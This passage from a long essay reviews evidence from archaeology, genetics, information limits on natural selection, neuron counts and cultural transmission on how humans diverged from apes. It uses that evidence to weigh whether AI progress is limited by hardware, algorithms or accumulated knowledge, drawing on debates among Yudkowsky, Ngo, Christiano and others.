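Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied in 2000 that the revolution was an illusion, created because archaeologists had dug mostly in Europe. In Africa, blades, pigments, bone tools and materials carried over long distances appear tens of thousands of years before Klein's date, at different times in different places. McBrearty and Brooks concluded that people in Africa had developed modern behaviour gradually and later took it to Europe. Later finds have mostly supported them on the dates. Pierced shells from Blombos Cave in South Africa, apparently beads, are about 76,000 years old, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Revisiting the Dawn of Human Cognition with Eleanor Scerri Manuel Will*. Similar beads from Morocco are about twice that age.

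Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will reviewed the African evidence in 2023 and also disagreed with the gradual account. They found that innovations did not accumulate steadily across the continent. Innovations appeared in some regions but not in neighbouring ones, and some later disappeared. Scerri and Will attribute this pattern largely to population size and how well groups were connected, and see no need to explain it by a change in the brain. *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins*, in American Scientist, objects to dividing early *Homo sapiens* into archaic and modern people, and recommends studying how much their behaviour varied instead.

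Klein could answer that a few beads don't demonstrate a modern mind, but the abilities of living people are harder for him to explain. Geneticists date the earliest splits among today's populations to well before 100,000 years ago, yet people in all of these populations have language and art and can learn mathematics. A mutation that arose 50,000 years ago would have had to reach every one of them through later interbreeding. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that they all inherited the capacity from shared ancestors.

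Sarah Constantin, who writes about science and technology, reads the archaeological record as weak evidence against a single origin, which seems right. If one change had produced modern behaviour, we would expect the signs of it to appear together in one place and then persist as they spread, but archaeologists have not found that pattern. The evidence is only weak because the record is so patchy. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* examines nearly complete inventories of the belongings of three African forager groups and concludes that many fully modern populations would leave scant evidence of being modern. We can therefore infer very little about what people were able to do from an absence of beads, and we can't use it to date the origin of an ability.

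Premise 1 holds in a moderate form. Animals have had complex brains for more than 500 million years, so even the whole period since the split from chimpanzees is only about 1% of the history of brains. The 50,000-year version is much less secure. Any argument that requires evolution to have had only 2,000 generations relies on that date, which has the weakest support of those available.

### What changed in the DNA

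Deutsch argued from the relatively tiny number of genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees. Where the two genomes line up, about 1.2% of the DNA letters, or roughly 35 million, are usually said to differ. Many other stretches don't line up, and Yoo and colleagues found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome either failed to align with another ape's or had no simple one-to-one match. Much of this is repetitive DNA, and some of it reflects the limits of the alignment methods, so the share that matters to the animal must be far smaller. Still, tens of millions of differences don't restrict the missing design to a single idea, and biologists have yet to find the few that matter.

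Some candidates are whole genes that only humans have, produced when a stretch of DNA was duplicated. Yoo and colleagues list *SRGAP2C*, *NOTCH2NL* and a gene in the *ARHGAP11* family, all associated with the evolution of the frontal cortex. Laboratory work suggests that *SRGAP2C*, a partial copy, interferes with the original gene and makes connections between neurons mature more slowly, and that the other two increase the number of cells that go on to produce neurons. These effects could plausibly make the brain larger or slower to develop, but it is unknown whether the genes also changed how the brain computes.

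Most of the important differences probably lie in regulatory DNA, which controls when and where genes are active. Geneticists first looked for stretches that had stayed almost the same throughout the mammals and then changed quickly in humans. That method can find only changes to DNA that already had a function. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* (Luo, Mangan and colleagues, 2025) instead looked for any region with at least 29 mutations in 500 letters since the common ancestor with chimpanzees. It used several genomes from people and from most of the other apes, to avoid mistaking differences among individuals for differences between species. It found 1,596 regions, which make up about 0.05% of the human genome. Some of them act as enhancers, switches that raise the activity of a gene, in developing brain and heart cells. Earlier work by the same group had found that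 many such enhancers came from DNA with no previous function. Evolution therefore made some new switches in this period as well as adjusting old ones, though a new switch is a much smaller change than a new mental mechanism.

The number of fast-changing regions does not measure how far an animal's abilities advanced. The same method found 2,517 such regions in chimpanzees, more than in humans, and 2,403 in bonobos. These regions are also unusually prone to mutation, although Luo and colleagues found signs that selection favoured some of the changes.

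Comparing modern humans with Neanderthals, whose ancestors separated from ours roughly 600,000 years ago, gives a far shorter list. A catalogue published in 2014 contained only 96 changes to the building blocks of proteins, in 87 proteins, that practically all living people shared and that Neanderthals and their relatives the Denisovans lacked. It also contained a few thousand changes in regulatory DNA. Sequencing more people tends to shorten the list, because some turn out to carry the older version. For example, experiments in 2022 suggested that the modern human version of the protein TKTL1 led to more neurons in the developing frontal cortex, but other researchers then pointed out that some living people have the Neanderthal version.

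The short list of genetic changes since the split from Neanderthals supports the recency argument only if Neanderthals lacked the abilities in question. They used fire, glued stone points to shafts and buried at least some of their dead. If they also had language, the changes that made it possible happened before the split and are not on the list.

### Why a few changes can have large effects

A small genetic difference can hide a complicated mechanism when an ability is gained, just as it can when one is lost, as with the broken vitamin C gene. Most mammals digest milk poorly after weaning because the gene for the enzyme lactase becomes less active. In many Europeans, a change to one DNA letter near that gene keeps it active for life, although the letter is not part of the instructions for making lactase.

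A trait can return even faster if its genes are still present but switched off. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) imagines a mole that still has the genes for an eye, with one gene keeping them switched off. Its descendants could regain a complete eye within a few generations.

A handful of genetic changes might also be enough to enlarge an ape's brain to human size. The cells that later produce neurons can double in number when they divide, so two extra rounds of division would give four times as many. In principle, that is more than enough for the increase.

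### One bit per generation

Another way to test premise 2 is to estimate how much useful information selection could have put into the genome in the time available. The population geneticist Motoo Kimura raised this question in 1961, and *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives a simple version of the reasoning. Suppose two parents have 16 children, of whom two survive to have children of their own. Selecting one in eight provides three bits of information, since a bit is a choice between two equal possibilities. If the parents have four children and two survive, selection provides one bit. Mammals get roughly one bit per generation, and that is the total for the whole population across all the traits under selection.

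Worden derived a similar limit in 1995. With an average of *n* offspring per pair,

bits gained per generation ≤ log₂(n / 2)

He measures information by the traits of the whole species. If half its members have blue eyes and half brown, and selection eventually leaves only blue, the species has gained one bit. Applied to the human line, with a round figure of 6.5 million years since the split, one bit per generation gives

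6,500,000 years ÷ 25 years = 260,000 generations

260,000 generations × 1 bit = 260,000 bits ≈ 32 kilobytes

The dates in Yoo and colleagues would lower this figure to between 220,000 and 252,000 bits. That total also has to cover upright walking, sweating, resistance to disease and everything else that changed. If a tenth of it went to the brain, a share Worden uses for illustration, that would be about three kilobytes. For comparison, the control program of Squirt, the light-avoiding robot, took 1,300 bytes.

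A bit in the genome can do more than a bit in a program written from scratch, because it can set off any process that a growing body can already carry out. The human addition can therefore have larger effects than its very small size in such comparisons suggests. It may also have many parts, even though it contains little information. In Worden's example, an innovation such as a new way of evading predators takes 40 bits and raises survival and reproduction by 20%. It evolves in ten steps, each taking about 130 generations to spread through half the population, so the whole innovation takes about 1,300 generations. At that rate, 200 such innovations could evolve one after another in 260,000 generations. The 40 bits is only an assumption, but 200 is well above the 10 to 25 adaptations implied by the remark in Yudkowsky's dialogue.

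Worden estimates that animal brains have evolved over something like 100 million generations and could have gained perhaps 10 million bits of design. The human brain's rapid growth lasted about two million years, so he thinks new design from that period accounts for at most a few percent of the total. He counts the period as 10,000 generations. At 25 years each it would be 80,000, which would still add less than a tenth of one percent of the total at the rate he assumes for brains. He infers that human brains differ from those of other primates mainly in "size and computational power". He therefore accepts premise 2 and uses it to argue that evolution mostly added more of the same circuits.

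Worden also uses the limit to argue against a single late mutation for language. That account may well be wrong, but his calculation doesn't refute it. The linguist Noam Chomsky and colleagues had suggested that people acquired "merge", the operation that combines words into phrases and phrases into longer phrases, in one rapid event within the last 200,000 years. If this took 24 bits of new design, the chance of one individual having them by luck is one in 2²⁴. With about 2¹³ people in the breeding population, the chance of it happening to anybody is one in 2¹¹, or about one in 2,000. But that is the chance in a single generation, and 200,000 years is 8,000 generations, so by Worden's own figures the event should have happened about four times.

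### How sex and weak selection raise the limit

A serious alternative to the one-bit rule came from the physicist David MacKay, who argued in 1999 that sexual reproduction lets a species gain information far more quickly. Worden describes MacKay's model in order to criticize it. Each genome is a row of *G* positions, each holding a good or a bad version, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. In a random population, fitness varies around its average by an amount proportional to √*G*. If the fitter half become the parents, the average rises by about that much in one generation. Sex shuffles the parents' genes into new combinations, which maintains the variation and lets selection repeat the gain. Otherwise the best genomes would soon take over and leave little variation to select from. A genome with 10⁸ relevant positions could gain about 10,000 bits per generation.

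Worden objects that fitness doesn't add up like this. A chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails, and a brain in which neurons connect to the wrong targets may not work at all, however good its other parts are. This is a fair criticism of MacKay's model as an account of how new organs arise, but it is much weaker for traits such as height, where thousands of variants have small effects that are almost additive. Selection can probably tune an existing design much faster than it can assemble a new one.

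Yudkowsky also found a problem with the rule. In a note added to *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, he said that his simulation of a sexually reproducing population had not given the expected results, and he asked readers not to cite his calculation of how much information a genome can maintain. He still believed in a gain of around one bit per generation because it seemed to fit what biologists observe. The later *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* says that the one-bit limit also seems to disagree with the simulation.

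Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They imagine evolution running many times from the same starting point, with selection and without it. The more the outcomes differ, the more information selection has supplied. Their result is

bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

where *N* is the size of the population, *k* is 2 when selection acts on both parents, and *C* measures, in bits, how unequally individuals reproduce. The early limits were roughly *C* alone. The new one is higher by a factor of about *N*, which for human ancestors was in the thousands.

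The difference arises because much of the strong selection on a gene goes into making the favoured version spread quickly, and only the final outcome counts as information. Weak selection barely changes how that version spreads but still shifts the odds of the outcome, so each bit of information requires very little selection. Selection can also shift the odds for thousands of genes at once, as long as sexual reproduction keeps shuffling them. Strong selection on a single gene can still be as inefficient as the old rule implied.

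In a hypothetical human example from Hledík and colleagues, a population of 10,000 and a *C* of 0.03 give a ceiling of 600 bits per generation, so a million generations could fill a tenth of the human genome. Over 260,000 generations, that rate gives 156 million bits, or about 20 megabytes, so the 32 kilobytes from the one-bit rule isn't a proven maximum. Hledík and colleagues think evolution is unlikely to have come near the ceiling, because some selection was probably strong and some later reversed itself, so the 20 megabytes shouldn't be read as an estimate of what happened.

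The actual amount is hard to measure, even with complete genomes. A simple method is to count the positions where a mutation would do harm and attribute two bits to selection for each. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, show that this can greatly overestimate the amount. Their model bacterium has five million positions, and the effect of each depends on all the others. It starts with a random genome and improves until no single change can help, which takes only about 17 beneficial mutations. Any mutation would then be harmful, so the method attributes 10 million bits to selection, even though the vast majority of the sequence is unchanged from the random start. Real genomes fall between this model, in which positions interact as much as possible, and MacKay's, in which they don't interact.

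Premise 2 is therefore doubtful if it means that evolution could have made only a few changes. It is more plausible as a claim about mechanisms whose parts are useless until they fit together, because fast, additive selection is worst at producing those. Evolution could still have made thousands of small adjustments to an ape's brain, which together might make a large difference without containing any principle that an engineer could copy.

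### Selection in the last 10,000 years

Ancient DNA lets geneticists track some of these changes over time. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, 10,016 of them with new data, together with 6,438 modern ones. Genetic variants can become more common through selection, migration or chance, so the team tested whether when a person lived helped predict which variants they carried, beyond what their ancestry predicted. A consistent trend across places and periods pointed to selection.

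They found 479 regions of the genome where the probability of selection was above 99%. A looser threshold gave 7,689 signals, about half of which would be expected to be false, so they project at least 3,800 real cases. Earlier studies using ancient DNA had found at most 21 at the strict standard. A typical favoured variant gave its carriers an advantage of a little under 1% per generation. The evidence of selection was clearest for immune traits, plausibly because farming and denser settlement brought new diseases. Directional selection explains only about 2% of all changes in the frequency of variants, and migration and chance are among the causes of the rest.

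The study gives little reason to think that evolution could have built new mental mechanisms within the last few thousand years, because selection worked mostly on variants that people already had. Making an existing variant more common changes the average person without adding a new mechanism. About a third of the favoured variants are ancestral, and another third arose by mutation long before selection began to favour them. At most a third look like new mutations that were beneficial from the start.

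The large number of cases doesn't contradict the one-bit rule either, because whether selection broke the limit also depends on how much each variant changed in frequency. Ten thousand years is 400 generations, so the rule allows 400 bits. If 3,800 variants had each gone from half the population to all of it, they would have supplied 3,800 bits by Worden's measure. A variant that goes from 50% to 60% supplies only 0.03 bits, so 3,800 of those would supply about 110.

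The findings about cognition need more careful interpretation. They are based on polygenic scores, which add up many genetic variants, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with a trait in people today. Akbari and colleagues found that the average score for intelligence-test results rose by 0.74 present-day standard deviations over 10,000 years. Scores for years of schooling and household income also rose. Most of the change happened more than 2,000 years ago, and it was spread over hundreds of regions of the genome. Variants associated with brain volume showed no detectable trend.

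These numbers don't mean that people became more intelligent by the same amount. The scores capture only part of the variation in test results among people alive today, and their weights come from data on people in industrial societies. For most of the period, nobody took an intelligence test or went to school, so selection must have acted on something else. It may have been metabolism, since the variants that raise the three scores overlap heavily with those that lower traits linked to type 2 diabetes. Selection can also change direction. In Iceland over the past century, it has acted against the variants that predict more schooling.

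Differences in ancestry can also mislead, because migration can produce a trend in scores that looks like selection. For height, Akbari and colleagues found a very strong trend that vanished once they corrected for ancestry. The trend in the schooling score survived the correction. It also appeared when they took the weights from East Asian studies and, less strongly, from comparisons within families. These results make it unlikely that migration explains the schooling trend, but they don't identify the trait that selection favoured. Scores also predict less accurately in populations unlike the one that supplied the weights, so they can't be used to rank populations by ability.

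A longer series of ancient genomes might show whether earlier selection also worked by shifting large numbers of existing variants. But such a series probably won't exist for the period from one to two million years ago, when much of the growth of the human brain happened. In The Debrief's *10000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating*, David Reich, who led the study, calls this period the most important in human evolution and treats it as beyond the reach of ancient DNA.

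## A larger brain, a new mechanism, or culture

Worden and Yudkowsky draw opposite conclusions from the same few million years because they disagree about what evolution changed. It may have enlarged an ape's brain without changing how it works, or it may have added a mechanism that apes lack. It may also have improved individual brains only modestly, with people surpassing apes because they began to keep and pass on what they learned. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, call the difference between people and other animals "poorly understood", so none of these explanations can be assumed.

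If larger brains made the difference, recent evolution is evidence that hardware is the constraint on AI. If a new mechanism did, it is evidence that software is the constraint. If culture did, this would suggest that the constraint is data and the number of minds adding to it.

### Counting neurons

Elephants are evidence against the idea that larger brains make animals more intelligent. An African elephant's brain weighs about 4.6 kilograms, three times as much as a human's. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted the neurons of one adult male by breaking the brain tissue down into a liquid full of cell nuclei, staining the nuclei of neurons and counting them in small samples. They found 257 billion neurons, compared with 86 billion in a person, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain known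 mainly for helping to control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which reasoning and language depend in people, had only 5.6 billion neurons, while the human cortex has about 16.3 billion in half the mass.

The result fits the idea that intelligence depends on the number of cortical neurons. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* describes elephants as less able than chimpanzees to use tools or recognise themselves in a mirror. But Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed counting neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together, and by that measure elephants should be much more intelligent than us. There may be good reasons to exclude the cerebellum, since the elephant's extra neurons may handle its trunk and its very low-pitched calls. Even so, the hypothesis had to be changed to fit the elephant, so the result supports it less than if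 it had been predicted.

Whales are a harder case. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37.2 billion neurons in its neocortex (nearly all of the cortex), about twice the human number. They counted roughly 200 neurons in thin sections from each of ten whales and scaled up. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) think such estimates are far too high because they are based on too little tissue. Using the liquid method, they found 3.2 billion cortical neurons in a minke whale, compared with an earlier thin-section estimate of 12.8 billion. The same group has predicted only about 3 billion for the pilot whale but didn't recount its neurons. If the 37 billion figure is right, having many cortical neurons is not enough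 for human intelligence.

The comparison with apes is more secure. Chimpanzees have an estimated 28 billion neurons in the whole brain and gorillas 33 billion, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, so people have about three times as many as chimpanzees. The human cortex has about twice as many neurons as the cortex of a gorilla or orangutan. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain follows the same rules relating size to neuron numbers as other primate brains. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that the layers of the human cortex and the proportions of its cell types also match those of other great apes, although people have more distinct cortical areas.

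All this looks like an enlarged ape brain, though not every part grew in exact proportion. By one classic measurement, the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, covers 29% of the cortical surface in people and 17% in chimpanzees. Yet *The prefrontal cortex* reports that it holds only about 8% of human cortical neurons, so whether it looks special depends on what one measures. Neuron counts also can't show whether the way neurons learn from experience has changed.

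### When remembering more looks like a new ability

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) make the best case that scale explains human thought. They define capacity as the amount of information the mind can store and pass between its systems in a given time. They argue that more densely packed neurons in the cortex produced a general increase in capacity, and that this increase is enough to explain everything distinctive about human thinking.

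Their argument depends on showing that a little more memory can look like a new ability. A learner who can remember only "AB" or "ABA" cannot notice the repetition in "ABAB". They tested the idea with a program that looks for a rule shorter than the data it has seen, as "write abb 100 times" is shorter than the 300 letters it produces. Very short sequences usually have no such rule, so even an ideal learner could only memorise them. The program could detect patterns once it could hold more than four or five items. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also has four parts, so an animal that can handle only three would seem to lack the whole idea of analogy.

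Computer science has a similar result. A machine whose memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of its input, can recognise only the simplest class of patterns and can't deal with phrases nested inside phrases. The theorem illustrates how more memory can change what a system can do, but it concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't establish that this happened in brains.

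Cantlon and Piantadosi collect many comparisons between people and other primates:

| Task | People | Other primates |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to choose the odd one out of three objects, to 90% accuracy | 203 trials at ages 3 to 5, 96 at age 6 | Chimpanzees 2,208 trials, monkeys 3,508 |
| Learning to tell sequences apart, to 90% accuracy | 30 trials | Macaques 400 trials |
| Repeating a series of locations | Above chance up to 6 items | Baboons reliably above chance only with 3 or 4 |
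| Finding matching pairs of cards | Keep track of 12 cards | Chimpanzees and macaques fewer than 4 |
| Recalling the positions of 6 briefly flashed numerals | 80% correct | Chimpanzees 65%, after a year of practice |

In the numerals task, chimpanzees performed within the human range with five numerals but worse than people with six, even though they had practised four times a week for a year. The task is nevertheless the source of a popular belief that chimpanzees have better working memory than people, which Vinding repeats in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*.

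A comparison of language learning supports the same conclusion. Researchers taught a child and a bonobo, with similar exposure to language, to use a keyboard of symbols and to understand spoken English. Over nine months the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 meaningful units to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood more than he produced. He could carry out requests he had never heard before, such as putting a ball on some pine needles, and could distinguish a request to put water in the coke from one to put coke in the water. He had trouble when a sentence named two things to act on, such as peas and sweet potatoes. That looks more like a shortage of memory than a complete lack of grammar, though the comparison involved only one animal and one child.

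These results count against a special mechanism for language alone, but not against a better general method of learning. People didn't evolve a special mechanism for picking the odd wooden block, but a better general method could help with that as well as with language. If a new program learned a task from a tenth as many examples as an older one, an engineer couldn't tell from that number alone whether it had a bigger network or a better learning method. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is difficult to measure directly. Much of the evidence for it consists of the differences in learning and memory that it is supposed to explain, and Sutskever's better learning method would explain many of them too.

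The modest size of the increase is also a problem for the view that a larger brain was enough. In Davidson's rough projection, effective compute in the largest AI training run grows fast enough to triple in about eight months. If tripling an ape's brain was all it took to get a human one, either apes were close to a threshold or brain size and training compute are hard to compare. I would not rule out either, and Cantlon and Piantadosi favour a threshold. They point out that some abilities seem to appear abruptly as neural networks grow, though they acknowledge that this is disputed. If they are right, a machine that already learned the way an ape does would mostly need more hardware to reach human intelligence.

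### A mechanism that apes lack

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) that human minds differ from other animals' in kind. They accepted that animals notice relations they can perceive, such as two shapes being alike. But they thought only people reason about relations between relations, as they must to see that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse. The same mechanism would help people understand hidden causes, other people's beliefs and grammar, so the proposal covers far more than a language module would.

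Tool use provides some of the best evidence of a gap between humans and other animals. In one experiment, an animal has to get a reward out of a tube without letting it drop into a trap. Rooks and chimpanzees learn to do this and can cope with a similar tube, but they fail when the new tube looks very different. Children can solve the different-looking tube from the age of four or five. Animals in the wild also rarely use one tool to make another. Trained animals learn about 300 words, while children know about 6,000 by the age of six. *Why language really is not a communication system* takes this difference in vocabulary as evidence that people have a distinct system of concepts behind their language. Chomsky's proposed operation for combining words into ever larger phrases is the best-known candidate for what changed in human evolution.

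But apes can do some things that, according to the theory, they can't. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" pass tests of relations between relations, and children younger than about four also tend to need such labels to pass. Crows and their relatives pass some of these tests. People from the Amazon and the United States readily continued sequences in a nested way, and macaques learned to do so after extra training. People can also follow only a little nesting in grammar, and hardly anyone can understand "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed."

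Newer ape studies make a sharp boundary harder to defend. In 2025, Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that wild bonobos combine calls so that one can modify the meaning of another. The same year, Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues found that chimpanzees looking for food changed their minds when given stronger evidence, and took into account whether earlier evidence had turned out to be unreliable. In 2026, Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye reported that Kanzi, a bonobo trained to use symbols, could keep track of imaginary juice as an experimenter pretended to pour it. Kanzi was a very unusual ape, and none of these tests required several levels of nesting. Penn and his colleagues could therefore still be right about the more demanding cases, though their claim has become narrower.

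Researchers also disagree about which mechanism matters. Proposals include imitation, understanding other minds, detecting cheats, recursion and a sense of geometry. Cantlon and Piantadosi object that these can't all be the one that matters most, and that a theory which adds a new adaptation for every human skill can explain anything. Having so many adaptations would also weaken the recency argument, which depends on there being few new mechanisms.

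Even if a single new mechanism explains human intelligence, it supports the case for missing software only if AI still lacks it. AI systems that produce new mathematics must somehow handle relations between relations. If that ability is what humans added, engineers have probably already obtained it by training large networks, without first discovering the principle.

### What toddlers do better than chimpanzees

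Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, thinks that comparing individual brains leaves out most of how humans became intelligent. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), he attributes human brilliance to sharing information within communities and across generations. He thinks that a person without this shared information would not generally be much cleverer than an ape, though most readers will suspect that he takes this too far.

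Esther Herrmann and colleagues provided the best-known experimental support in 2007. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tests about the physical world, such as finding hidden rewards and judging quantities, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged 68%, and the orangutans 59%. On social tests, such as copying a solution or working out what someone was pointing at, the children scored 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. If the children simply had more brainpower, they should have done better on both kinds of test.

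The experimenters were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage in the social tests. The children were also only two and a half. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the view that an ape can do anything a child can until the child is about three, when a wider advantage appears, so the tests might have missed it. That would explain the equal physical scores, but not why the children already did twice as well on the social tests.

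Culture alone can't explain human intelligence, because apes raised among people don't become like people. They fall short of children even when they receive more direct teaching. Children must inherit something that lets them make use of the teaching, which could be more memory, a better learning method, or just a stronger interest in what other people do.

The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that the inherited part may be small. In her view, genes gave people a more sociable temperament, more attention to faces and voices, and stronger general learning and memory. Children acquire imitation, an understanding of other minds and even language from other people, much as they learn to read. If she is right, a mechanism can itself be learned. That weakens the division between software and data, since an AI might acquire new ways of thinking from its training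 material without anyone designing them.

A small inherited improvement could have had large effects on culture. Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, uses work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how faithfully skills are copied. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the expected number of learners up to and including the first one to get it wrong is

1 / (1 − p)

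At 90% accuracy that is 10 learners, at 95% it is 20, and at 99% it is 100. So slightly better memory or attention could make a skill last much longer, and give people time to improve it. A reader commented on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so the number of skills a group could maintain might rise gradually. That seems a fair point about separate skills, but it is weaker when one skill depends on another, because a group that loses an early skill also loses everything built on it.

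The long delay between having a capacity and making full use of it also favours culture as the explanation. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* analyses sequences of marks made by early hunter-gatherers in Europe. The sequences could encode about as much information as the earliest proto-cuneiform, the forerunner of writing in Mesopotamia, which appeared some 35,000 years later. Humans presumably did not need larger brains to develop writing in that time.

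If the cultural account is right, the important input for AI is accumulated knowledge. Language models are trained on a large part of what people have written down, so they start after the cultural jump without having gone through it. Further progress would depend on adding to that knowledge. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* describes culture as a search that runs on many brains in parallel and survives the death of any one of them, so it does more than connect brains faster. Many AI systems that shared their discoveries could run such a search too. Running a large population of them would take a lot of computing power, however, so hardware could still be scarce even under the cultural account.

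### What the growth of the brain shows about its value

Hominid brains grew much larger, and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* Yudkowsky tries to infer from this what the extra size was worth. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19%, and further thinking were worth little, selection would favor a smaller brain. Brains grew instead, so he concludes that better algorithms must have made additional neurons more valuable. Similarly, when lighting becomes cheaper, people may use so much more of it that their total spending on it rises.

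A simple model, which isn't in his paper, shows how much this leaves open. Let a brain's benefit to survival and reproduction be *A* × *S*^*r*, where *S* is its size, *A* is the quality of its wiring and *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the benefit keeps up as size increases. If each unit of size costs *c*, the best size is

S = (r × A / c)^(1 / (1 − r))

Suppose the best size has become four times as large. If *r* is 0.5, the wiring must have become twice as good, and making the old brain four times larger without rewiring it would have doubled its benefit. If *r* is 0.9, the wiring only had to improve by about 15%, and size alone would have multiplied the benefit by 3.5. The fossils would show the same growth in both cases. Yudkowsky accepts this limit on the evidence. He thinks the growth shows that better algorithms raised the returns to size, but reveals very little about what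 a larger brain would have achieved with the old algorithms.

The model also suggests a weakness in the claim he is confident about. Brains would have grown just as much if the wiring had stayed the same and *c* had fallen, for example because our ancestors found richer food. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that our ancestors may have overcome an energy limit that still applies to other apes. Culture could also raise *A* without any rewiring, since a large memory is more useful when there is more to learn from other people. Henrich thinks this became a loop, with more know-how favouring bigger brains, which in turn allowed more know-how. So the growth is good evidence that larger brains were an advantage, but weaker evidence that better algorithms were the reason.

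Even with these doubts, Yudkowsky's argument still counts against the view that every step up in intelligence must take exponentially more hardware, because the human brain is only about four times the size of an ape's, not a hundred times. The argument doesn't support forecasts based on when computers will reach a fixed speed. He considers those pointless because better algorithms keep changing how much a given amount of hardware can do.

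### Whether evolution was trying

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the jump from apes to humans shows how valuable any change was, whether in brain size or in algorithms. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he argues that evolution barely selected for technology, science or the accumulation of culture until late. Chimpanzees' evolutionary success depended on other abilities, so it would not be surprising if simple changes made them much better at technology. He adds that individuals gain little from passing on knowledge, even when their group gains a great deal, so selection for doing so would have been weak.

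Christiano was arguing against the expectation that AI will also make a sudden leap. Developers select for usefulness all the time, he says, so usefulness should grow more steadily than it did in our ancestors. His argument also matters for the question of hardware or software. If a chimpanzee's brain could have supported far more technology had evolution selected for that, then the gap between chimpanzees and humans exaggerates how much both the extra neurons and any new mechanism contributed.

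Ngo is only partly persuaded. He roughly estimates how likely each of three reasons is to be the most important in explaining why other animals might lack advanced culture. He gives 45% to Christiano's explanation, that selection didn't directly favour culture, 40% to culture being of little use to an animal whose other abilities are well below ours, and 15% to culture being too complex for such an animal to acquire. He also thinks AI developers probably won't pursue every simple and powerful improvement. The field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. If researchers overlook an idea while computers improve, a hardware overhang builds up, and the leap will be larger when they find it.

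Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that Ngo was treating evolution as though it had tried to produce culture and failed. A physicist who takes up abstract algebra late may learn it very quickly, but that doesn't mean the physicist had been overlooking it, because learning algebra wasn't the goal. The two agreed on a hypothetical test in which someone breeds monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys to improve much more smoothly than our ancestors did, and Ngo leaned slightly the other way.

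In a discussion with Yudkowsky the following year, Ngo put more weight on culture, saying that a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the human jump and would not be present in the training of AI. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) gives a reason for this view. The animals of one generation together take many billions of small learning steps, but what they learn is lost when they die, and only a slight genetic change carries over. Culture gave humans a way around that loss. AI developers can keep a trained system and copy it, so they never faced this bottleneck. Yudkowsky answered Ngo that AI will have its own thresholds, even if nobody can yet name them. Ngo thought that people would soften those thresholds by doing whatever the machines could not.

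### A step that can happen only once

Vinding goes further and argues that nothing like the step from ape to human can happen again. Unlike chimpanzees, people have a symbolic language that can describe the history of life or the limits of computing, and they improve on their ancestors' inventions. Each of these was a step from nothing to something, so a more capable machine could have better theories and technology than ours but couldn't be the first to have any. Vinding adds that most of the change happened between early humans and people today, whose brains are much alike, so he attributes it largely to culture. He therefore doesn't expect a single improved machine to reproduce it.

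He uses chess to argue that the range of human ability is wide. Computers first beat human novices in the 1950s and the world champion in 1997, and over that period the hardware became about a million times more powerful. He concedes that chess is only one game, but if it is typical, the gap between ordinary and outstanding human performance is large, and a machine slightly better than the best person would not be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.

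Yudkowsky had considered this kind of argument seven years earlier. He grants that language may have been a threshold that our ancestors could cross only once, but he doubts that people have fully crossed it. We still can't transfer a complete skill from one person to another or make a thousand copies of Einstein, and AI systems could do the equivalent. The printing press also only improved how people passed on knowledge, yet change after it was much faster than after the invention of writing.

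I think Vinding is right that the first step can't be repeated, but wrong to infer much from that about the size of later steps. In his own example, energy, our ancestors had only what they could digest, while people now harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. Nearly all of that increase came after people first made fire.

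## Whether intelligence rests on few principles

Engineers may have to build the mechanisms humans share with other apes as well as the human additions, so the amount of work depends on the size of the whole design. The missing ape mechanisms are a much weaker objection to the recency argument if a few principles cover the whole design. If a mind needs hundreds of separate mechanisms, much work may remain even if only one of them is recent.

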